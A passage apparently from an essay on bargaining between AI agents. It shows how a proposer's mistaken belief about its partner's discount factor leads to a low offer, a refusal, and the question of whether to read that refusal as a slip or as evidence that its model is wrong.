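where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ the responder's. If both are 0.9, the responder gets about 47. If the responder's is only 0.4, it gets about 6. Now suppose both agents' instructions say 0.9, but the proposer believes that its partner's say 0.4. It offers 6, and the partner, which expects 47, refuses.

The proposer's model assigned zero probability to that refusal. Like player 2 when an unexpected job arrives, the proposer can treat the refusal as a slip or as a sign that its model is wrong. If it treats the refusal as a slip, it will keep making offers that its partner rejects. Liang and Xu's agents never faced this problem because they knew each other's discount factors.
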